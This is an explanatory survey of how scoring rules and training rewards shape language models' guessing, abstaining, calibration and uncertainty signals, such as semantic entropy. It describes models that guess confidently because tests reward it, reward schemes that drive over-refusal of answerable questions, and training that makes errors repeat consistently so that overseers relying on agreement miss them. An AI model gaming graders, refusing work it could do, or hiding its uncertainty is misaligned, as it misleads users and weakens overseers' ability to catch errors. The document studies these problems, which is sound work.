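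With t at zero, abstaining never scores better than guessing, and most tests of language models use that setting. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to school exams, where a pupil who wrote "John Smith" for every unknown name might gain one mark in a whole school career and would lose none. Embarrassment stops most pupils from doing this, but models have no such deterrent in training unless developers add one.

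### Stating the score in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. To see whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, they tried it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. In the method they used, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the software returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know".

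The prompt in the first comparison did not include the scoring rule. The shares below are calculated from the published average scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, wrong and abstained without the check | Right, wrong and abstained with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
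| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check cut errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time because it also withheld some correct answers. About a third of the Gemini answers it withheld were correct, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5. The check also let through every error that a model made twice. After the check, Claude still answered 54 percent of the questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong.

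In the second comparison, the prompt included the scoring rule. The next table shows the average score per question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention.

| Model | Errors cost nothing: without check | With check | Errors cost 1: without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
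| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Now the check helped in every case, so a developer had no reason to drop it. But it helped partly because the check itself had changed. When errors carried no penalty, the prompt included an instruction to guess, and the software had the model choose the better of its two responses instead of abstaining. The small gains in that column therefore show that developers can adapt a method to a test when its rule is stated, not that the original check improves accuracy.

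Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1 per error, it raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did with the rule hidden. GPT-5 gained much more from the check than from the stated rule. Claude's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when it was prompted to guess, so it had earlier abstained on some questions it would have answered correctly.

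The models did not follow the stricter rules well. In nearly every case, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of the model's answers were right, although it should have answered only when it had a better than 75 percent chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues ran the queries in February 2026, using default settings. All four companies have released newer models since, so these rates may not hold for the models people use now.

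Two models with similar accuracy can make very different numbers of errors. In 2025 figures from Kalai and colleagues for two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5's mini model but made nearly three times as many errors. The 2026 paper repeated the test and added a prompt telling both models to guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
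| o4-mini, rule hidden | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rule hidden | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it guessed less, not because it knew less. When told to guess, it answered an extra 62 percent of the questions but gained only 6 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of those extra answers was right. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43 percent were right. It was therefore abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though most of the answers it did give were also wrong. With the rule hidden, GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is even a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

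### Rewards that separate errors from abstentions

A developer can also build the penalty for wrong answers into training. Wei and colleagues gave each reply a reward of 1 if it was right, 0 if it abstained and −1 if it was wrong, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 0.5. They trained with GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt.

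Suppose ten replies to the question about Velde include two that give the correct year, 1847, five that give other years and three that say "I don't know". The average reward is −0.3. An abstention scores above this average, so the update makes abstaining more likely. Its advantage is +0.38, compared with +1.66 for a correct reply and −0.90 for a wrong one. If the reward were −1 for anything other than a correct answer, abstentions and errors would both have an advantage of −0.5, and the update would not favour "I don't know" over a wrong year.

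With c correct and w wrong replies among n, the average reward is (c − w)/n, so abstaining becomes more likely when wrong replies outnumber correct ones and less likely in the opposite case. By this formula, a group with one correct reply and many wrong ones encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe any group that includes a correct reply as discouraging it. They did find that abstention declined over training across all groups with a correct reply.

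In the earlier table, the error rate was 43 points lower with this reward than with the two-level reward, and accuracy was 6 points lower. With retrieved documents, the error rate was 29 points lower and accuracy 8 points lower. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions. On MuSiQue, where answers require several linked facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.9 percent of questions correctly before training. After training, it answered 3.6 percent correctly and abstained on 91 percent.

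Such a reward can also stop the model from learning. *KARL (2026)* describes an "abstention trap" in models that start out mostly wrong. Early groups contain many errors and few correct replies, so training pushes the model towards abstaining before it has found the right answers. Whenever the model abstains in every reply in a group, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The models that Wei and colleagues trained did not end up abstaining on everything, which suggests that the risk depends on the starting model and the questions.

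Goldberg anticipated that reinforcement learning could not teach a model to write "I don't know" if the model never wrote it in the first place. He proposed training the model on some examples of abstaining before starting reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such examples helped models abstain when they should, provided the developers applied them carefully. It also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without badly reducing accuracy, especially in larger models.

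*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) successfully used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 1 for admitting uncertainty and 0 for an error. This made t equal to 1, so no uncertain answer was worth the risk, and the model could have earned the full reward by always abstaining. After training, however, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5 percent of GPQA, and it lost less than 15 percent of its previous accuracy. According to the paper, this happened because keeping confident answers and replacing doubtful ones earns the reward with the least change to the model.

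The earlier formula for training with a penalty on departures from the starting model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on one training question, wrong 18 percent and abstains 2 percent. Training removes the wrong answers and, if the penalty is small but not zero, keeps the ratio of right answers to abstentions the same, so the model ends up right 98 percent of the time. On a harder question, where it starts at 2 percent right, 78 percent wrong and 20 percent abstaining, it ends up abstaining 91 percent of the time. The starting model's ratio therefore determines whether the trained model mostly answers or mostly abstains, as a threshold would. To do the same on a new question, which has no answer key, the model must also have learned to distinguish the two kinds of question.

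### Problems with no solution

Training models to reason has often made them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that lacked a definite answer, for example because details were missing or a premise was false. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in maths and science, which the training covered. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

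In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 percent or less.

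In one of their examples, someone erases one number from a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said that the run began at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that detail, a model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but a run of 35 numbers starting at 18 also fits, with 21 erased. The user could not tell from the reply that the model had made an assumption.

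Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems from 8 to 85 percent. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on GSM8K and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of 40 contest problems. The smallest model learned almost nothing from this mixture and needed about three times as many unanswerable problems.

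Their reward explains why some accuracy had to go. Let q be the probability that a problem has no solution, and p the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Refusing earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing is better when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For an easy problem, with p at 0.9, the model should refuse only if q is above 47 percent. For a hard one, with p at 0.1, it should refuse if q is above about 9 percent. The reward therefore encourages the model to call hard problems unanswerable, although the model earns nothing for wrongly refusing a problem.

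Training on maths also affected how the same Qwen model handled factual questions. Its refusal rate on factual questions with no known answer, taken from the SelfAware dataset, rose from 9 to 99 percent. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they used only unanswerable questions from that dataset, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100 percent. Testing the model on ordinary factual questions as well would have shown whether it could tell the two kinds apart.

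Models may already detect when they can't answer a question but fail to say so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to turn this into an explicit abstention. If that is right, rewarding abstention could build on a signal the model already has.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

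To measure excessive caution, an evaluator needs to know what the model would have answered. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-Chat-13B's answers before and after training it to admit ignorance. It measured how often the trained model refused questions it had previously answered correctly, and how often it refused questions it could not answer correctly. The model is old, but few studies report both measures. These are the results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

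| Method | Refused, of questions it could not answer | Refused, of questions it had got right |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in the prompt to say it can't answer | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| "I can't answer" as the example reply to unknown questions | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| The same, with a verbal statement of confidence before other answers | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| Ten sampled replies as examples, with "I can't answer" in place of each wrong one | 67.7% | 15.9% |

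Merely permitting the model to say it did not know gave the worst trade-off. The model withheld more correct answers than it did after two of the training methods, and avoided fewer errors than after any of them. The last method prevented the most errors, but it also lost more correct answers than the table suggests, because the model had been right on 74 percent of these questions. Refusing 15.9 percent of those means losing about 12 correct answers in every 100 questions to avoid at most 18 wrong ones. On a test where the model was mostly wrong, the same two percentages would mean losing far fewer correct answers for each error avoided. On a different set of questions, the last method led the model to refuse 24.4 percent of those it had got right.

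Yang and colleagues also found some support for Schulman's argument. They trained the model on the correct answers to all the training questions, including about a quarter whose answers it was very unlikely to know. It then got only 87.7 percent right on a set of questions chosen because it could answer them before the training. The models trained to say when they did not know an answer all stayed above 95 percent.

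### Leaving out the doubtful part

A refusal discards the whole answer even if most of it is right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) instead trains a model to leave out only the parts it cannot support. The training data comes from the model itself, in four steps:

1. The model writes a reply to a training question, guided by four examples.
2. Software splits the reply into fragments, such as single facts in a biography or lines of a calculation.
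3. A larger model, Llama-3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference answer or a Wikipedia article.
4. The software deletes wrong facts from a biography. In maths, medicine and code, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it cuts the reply at the first error and adds "Unsure from here".

Training on the edited replies avoids the problem that Schulman described, because the model could already produce every statement left in them. Developers can also choose how cautious the model becomes. The software samples five replies to each question, and if developers use one of the weaker replies to estimate what the model can do, the estimate is lower and the trained model says less.

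In its most cautious setting, HALT raised the share of correct fragments in Llama-3-70B's replies from 51 to 87 percent, averaged over the four subjects. But the replies contained only 25 percent of the fragments needed for full answers, about half as many as after ordinary training. Taken at face value, these averages mean that for every 100 fragments needed for full answers, ordinary training produced about 47 right and 45 wrong, and HALT about 25 right and 4 wrong.

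Part of that improvement could come from writing less, so the researchers also cut random amounts from the end of ordinary replies until they matched HALT's in length. HALT did better than these shortened replies on a combined measure of correctness and completeness. How useful a partial answer is depends on the task. Half a biography is still useful, but half a program may not run, and a calculation that stops early lacks the result the user wanted. When GPT-5 compared a less cautious HALT model with the base model, it preferred HALT's reply for 66 percent of the biographies but only 42 to 45 percent of the other tasks.

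A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful parts of a reply and labels them "Uncertain". In maths, medicine and code, the unlabelled parts were about as reliable as HALT's shortened replies, and the full replies were about as complete as those from ordinary training. This seems better when someone will check the answer, since a labelled guess is easy to ignore. It is riskier when a program reads the reply and drops the labels.

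### Saying something vaguer

A model can also keep its answer correct by making it less precise, though it then tells the user less. In Ellinger and Groh's test, reducing dates to the year raised accuracy from 38 to 75 percent. If all the original answers had named a day, they would have averaged 0.38 on the test's scale of informativeness before any penalty for errors, and the years would have averaged 0.40. The vaguer answers would thus have conveyed as much correct information with far fewer mistakes. With the test's penalty of 1 for each error, the averages become −0.24 for the original answers and 0.15 for the years.

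Yona and colleagues score such answers with a list of correct answers to each question, ordered from most to least precise. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any of them. Its informativeness is

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

where i is the position of the match in the list, and a reply that matches nothing scores zero. The number λ sets how quickly vaguer answers lose value. The table works this out for the model that gives each of five years in the 1840s a probability of 20 percent.

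| Answer | Chance of being right | Average score, λ = 0.69 | Average score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five years | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "The 1840s" | 100% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| "The nineteenth century" | 100% | 0.25 | 0.02 |

With the smaller λ, naming the decade scores highest. With the larger one, guessing a year scores higher even though the guess is wrong four times in five, because the score doesn't penalize errors. Moving one step down the list, to a vaguer answer, raises the score only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than e^λ. Scoring on accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, because it gives "the nineteenth century" full marks even when the model could have named the day.

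A vague answer can also leave the reader unsure why it is vague. "In the nineteenth century" might mean that the model can't give a more precise date, or that it treated the question as casual. A few more words, as in "In the 1840s, but I don't know the year", make the reason clear.

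## Whether a narrowed model still shows its uncertainty

A model can state its uncertainty in its answer, as in "in the 1840s, but I don't know the year". If it just answers "1843", there are three other ways to check for uncertainty. A user can ask the question several more times and see whether the answers differ. Software can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, if the provider makes them available. Or the user can ask the model how confident it is. Narrowing affects these signals differently, so a model can stop showing uncertainty in one and still show it in another.

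Token entropy, a common summary of the probabilities, is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over a single reply. To get a stated confidence, a user can ask the model for a number. The user can also ask whether the answer is true and have software read the probability of the token "True", a method called P(True). Written numbers can be erratic. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports different levels of stated confidence across replies that give the same answer to a question.

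### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to look for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Following Kuhn and colleagues, the method samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy over the groups. In this version, the model answers ten times at a temperature of 1, and once more at 0.1 to give the reply that counts as its actual answer. Software compares each new sample with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It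 then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

In symbols, with c for a group and s for an answer in it,

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

If the provider does not reveal probabilities, the share of replies in each group can replace P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. The table applies this version to the question about Velde, who was born in 1847.

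| Ten replies | Groups | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 four times, 1843 three times, 1848 twice, 1841 once | 4 | 1.28 nats | Right |
| 1847 ten times | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 1843 in ten different sentences | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

With one group, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whatever the answer is. Software that withheld high-entropy answers would withhold the right year in the first row and show the wrong year in the third.

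Researchers usually score such methods by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True).

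Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to long answers. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim was more likely to be false when the new answers disagreed.

They say explicitly that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Their results therefore depend on how many of a model's errors vary from one reply to the next, and narrowing can change that number.

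### Ten replies, one answer

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tried to measure how often sampling a chatbot again produces nothing new. Liu sampled ten replies at a temperature of 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which concentrates on common misconceptions. All ten replies formed a single group on 40 percent of the questions under one grouping method and on 79 percent under another.

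On the 40 percent of questions where every semantic entropy score was zero, its AUROC was necessarily 0.500 because every pair of answers tied. Token entropy gave a weak signal on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603, so it ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one about six times in ten. Over all 790 questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.427, which is worse than chance.

The 40 and 79 percent figures call for a lot of caution. *The Alignment Tax* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody appears to have replicated it. The 40 percent figure comes from a method that compares spelling, not meaning. It counts two replies as the same answer if they share at least 40 percent of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. "Velde was born in 1843" and "Velde was born in 1847" share 19 of 21 pairs, so they would count as the same. The 79 percent figure comes from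 embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and depends on how similar two lists must be to count as a match.

When Liu grouped replies that implied each other, as Farquhar and colleagues do, all the replies to a question fell into one group for only 6 to 9 percent of the first 200 questions. Grouping by spelling gave 28.5 percent on the same questions. Liu argues that the implication test separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details. That is plausible for replies of a sentence or two, but it leaves the true share of questions whose replies all agree very uncertain.

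A stricter cutoff for merging replies can only break groups up, so it should leave fewer questions with a single group. In Liu's results for the spelling method, the share of these questions instead rises from 28 to 55 percent as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In a separate check with embeddings on 50 questions, the share falls as expected, from 94 to 14 percent. Either the description of the spelling method's cutoff or the results for it must be wrong.

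The comparison between models is more useful, because it applies one method to all of them. When answers were grouped by spelling, those from the base version of Qwen3-14B all fell into one group on 1 percent of 200 questions, and those from the instruction-trained version did so on 28.5 percent. The rate was only 5.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.5 percent for Tulu-3, another model with preference training. When Liu raised the limit on reply length from 40 to 200 tokens, the rate for Qwen on 50 questions fell from 32 to 8 percent, partly because longer texts overlap less.

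Liu's explanation is that preference training removes variety between replies but leaves much of the uncertainty in the token probabilities. The evidence for this is weaker than Liu suggests. In a model based on Mistral-7B, instruction tuning and preference training together lowered token entropy by 34 percent, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, but lowered the average number of groups among ten replies by only 14 percent, from 9.3 to 8.0. By these measures, the token probabilities narrowed more than the replies did.

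The results from Farquhar and colleagues are also evidence against a general failure to show uncertainty. Their models included Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through preference training, and semantic entropy still scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families. The difference is probably due largely to the questions, because a test built around misconceptions will contain many errors that a model makes every time, and Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from their claims.

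### Errors that repeat every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about such errors. The researchers took a model's answer from greedy decoding and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all the others had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several signals could separate right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

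| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly here, since Tan and colleagues chose the errors for their consistency. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary. If every wrong answer and 80 percent of the right ones have an entropy of zero, then 80 percent of the pairs of right and wrong answers tie, and in the other 20 percent the right answer looks less certain. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and a user who went by agreement would do worse than chance.

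In the other rows, token probabilities also lost most of their value, which is a reason not to expect much from the token entropy that Liu recommends. The classifier lost less, so some of these models represented their repeated errors differently from facts they got right. But it needs access to the network and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its score on repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

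Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Tan and colleagues found this in Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test newer models. If the pattern holds for those too, repeating a question will fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

Adding a second model helped because different models seldom repeat the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer, then trained another classifier on the second model's internal activity. Even models with 3 billion parameters raised the detection score for Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845.

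### Removed, hidden or lost

A model may give identical replies because it no longer has reason to be uncertain, because its uncertainty remains but the sampled replies don't show it, or because training removed the uncertainty without correcting the answer.

| What happened to the uncertainty | Example | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | A document in the prompt gives the right year, and the model answers 1847 | There is no error to reveal |
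| Still in the model | The model gives 1843 a probability of 0.90 and 1847 a probability of 0.07 | Token probabilities, a search for less likely answers, or a classifier reading the network |
| Lost | The model gives 1843 a probability of 0.9999 under every wording, and its internal activity looks the same as for facts it has right | A document, a person or another model |

Ten identical replies are weak evidence even about the probability the model gives that answer. If it gives 1843 a probability of 0.90, ten independent replies will all be 1843 with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.75, this would still happen in about one of every 18 sets of ten replies.

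Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that when a model gives very short answers, 30 to 50 percent of its samples repeat earlier ones. They replace sampling with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial answers at each step and returns that many different finished answers, each with its probability. Their basic measure of uncertainty is

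$$\hat{U} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)}$$

Here y* is the answer the model gave, b_i is one of the M answers from beam search, and s is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model answers 1843, and beam search returns 1843 with probability 0.90, 1847 with 0.07 and 1848 with 0.02. If different years have a similarity of zero, the estimated uncertainty is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, close to the true value of 0.10. If ten samples were all 1843, the estimate would be zero. The answers need to be weighted by probability because counting all three equally would give 0.67.

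Beam search misses any answer outside its list, while sampling suffers from chance. Fadeeva and colleagues work out when the first problem is the smaller one. The error from leaving out answers is at most 1 − m, where m is the total probability of the answers on the list. The typical error from M random samples is at most 1/(2√M). Beam search is therefore sure to have the lower expected squared error when

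$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

which is 0.842 for ten answers. A small Gemma model met this condition on 22.7 percent of 2,000 trivia questions, and on 40.9 percent of those with the shortest answers. Beam search can also win when the condition fails, and Fadeeva and colleagues report consistent improvements across six sets of questions.

One of their illustrations also shows the method's limit. When asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, the model answers Canberra in all five samples. Beam search gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and also finds other cities, including the correct answer, Melbourne. The measured confidence drops from 100 to 90 percent, which describes the model more accurately but is still far too high for a wrong answer.

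Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, look for missing answers by lowering, at each step, the probability of tokens that would make a new answer similar in meaning to an earlier one. This makes unusual answers too common, so the method weights each answer by its original probability divided by its altered one. An answer whose probability was raised from 0.05 to 0.50 counts for a tenth as much. The method found more groups of meaning with the same number of samples.

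A user who can't see the model's probabilities can look for uncertainty by rewording the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base version's. Asking a chatbot a question in ten different wordings may therefore reveal uncertainty that asking it ten times in the same wording would miss. But if the model has lost all trace of an alternative answer, sampling more of its answers will not recover it, however the question is worded.

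### Calibration after preference training

Agreement is a useful measure of confidence if it matches how often the answers are right. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, described earlier, were early evidence that later training can damage this match, though not equally in every case. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55 percent of the time.

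Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) made a much broader measurement in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They had models answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on maths and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

When they answered directly, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many of the models with later training were not, and were typically overconfident. To see which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the one with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Restoring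 Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods compared.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training optimises. Pretraining minimises a loss that miscalibration increases, as in the argument by Kalai and colleagues, so it should keep the size of the largest group close to how often that group is right. This works only if the network can predict how its answer is likely to come out before it starts generating it. Preference training optimises for reward instead, which doesn't push the probabilities to match accuracy in this way.

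That condition fails when a model reasons in writing, because it usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation. On maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it was only modestly more common than the others. The amount of disagreement among a model's answers can therefore overstate the chance of error as well as understate it.

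The role of instruction tuning is less clear than the Mistral comparison suggests. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models noticeably overconfident on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The two results could both be right, because this paper scored the probability of each option, while the Mistral comparison counted groups of free answers, and the training data also differed. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each training target's probability from the correct token to the others, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

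Other methods correct a model's confidence after training. Researchers usually evaluate them by expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model as a reference for correcting a chatbot's confidence. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2 to 7.0 percent. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with instruction tuning and DPO, it fell from 25.2 to 5.4 percent on medical questions.

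Such a correction can make confidence match accuracy on average without showing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 99 percent, and 68 are right. Lowering every figure to 68 percent makes the model perfectly calibrated, but the 32 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the right ones. In Liu's results, fitting a single curve to the token entropy scores cut their calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021, but this kind of rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it could not raise the AUROC above about 0.6. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that better calibration may also lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

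*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes a training reward meant to make agreement between replies informative again. It rewards right replies more when they agree with the other replies to the same question, and wrong replies more when they disagree. If none of ten replies is right, this reward pushes them apart, whereas the majority reward used in self-training would pull them together. A model that learned this well would scatter its answers when it was wrong. Users could notice the scatter without an answer key, although developers need one to train the model.

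### What graders and overseers can check

Narrow answers are easier to grade automatically. A program can check a letter or a year against an answer key, but a free reply needs a judge, and judges can disagree. In Liu's test, an automatic grader that looked for matching words marked 25.9 percent of the 790 replies as correct and left many as ambiguous, while a language model marked 54.6 percent as correct. Almost all of that difference would have disappeared if every reply had been a single letter.

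People who oversee a model in use mostly have no answer key, so they may be tempted to rely on agreement between repeated samples instead. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes answers as more trustworthy when repeated samples agree, and recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" for clinical work. Agreement was associated with accuracy in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, so it is a reasonable way to decide which answers to check first. It is not a good reason to leave an answer unchecked, especially if the developer has trained the model to repeat itself.

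Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each several times. On 50 of them its replies agree, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its replies differ, and the most common answer is right on 20. A reviewer with time to check 50 answers would choose the ones where the replies differ, and would find 30 of the 32 errors. Now the developer trains the model to give its most common answer every time. It still gets 68 questions right, so an accuracy test would show no change. But its replies now always agree, so the reviewer has to choose 50 answers at random and will find about 16 errors.

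Liu suggests sampling ten replies to each of a set of questions and distrusting agreement if, for more than 5 percent of the questions, all ten replies fall into a single group. This rule would reject a good model tested on easy questions, such as "What language do people speak in Cuba?", because it should give a single answer to nearly all of them. A better test uses questions with known answers and measures how often the model is right when its replies agree, both before and after narrowing. In the example above, that figure falls from 96 to 68 percent.

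When the correct answers aren't known, the most useful checks use a source outside the model. For example, a reviewer can look up a birth year in a document. A second model can also help, because different models often make different mistakes, but agreement between two models means less if they were trained on the same text or if one was trained on the other's replies. A developer can also keep the version from before the training and send it the same questions, so that a reviewer can see which ones used to get varying answers.
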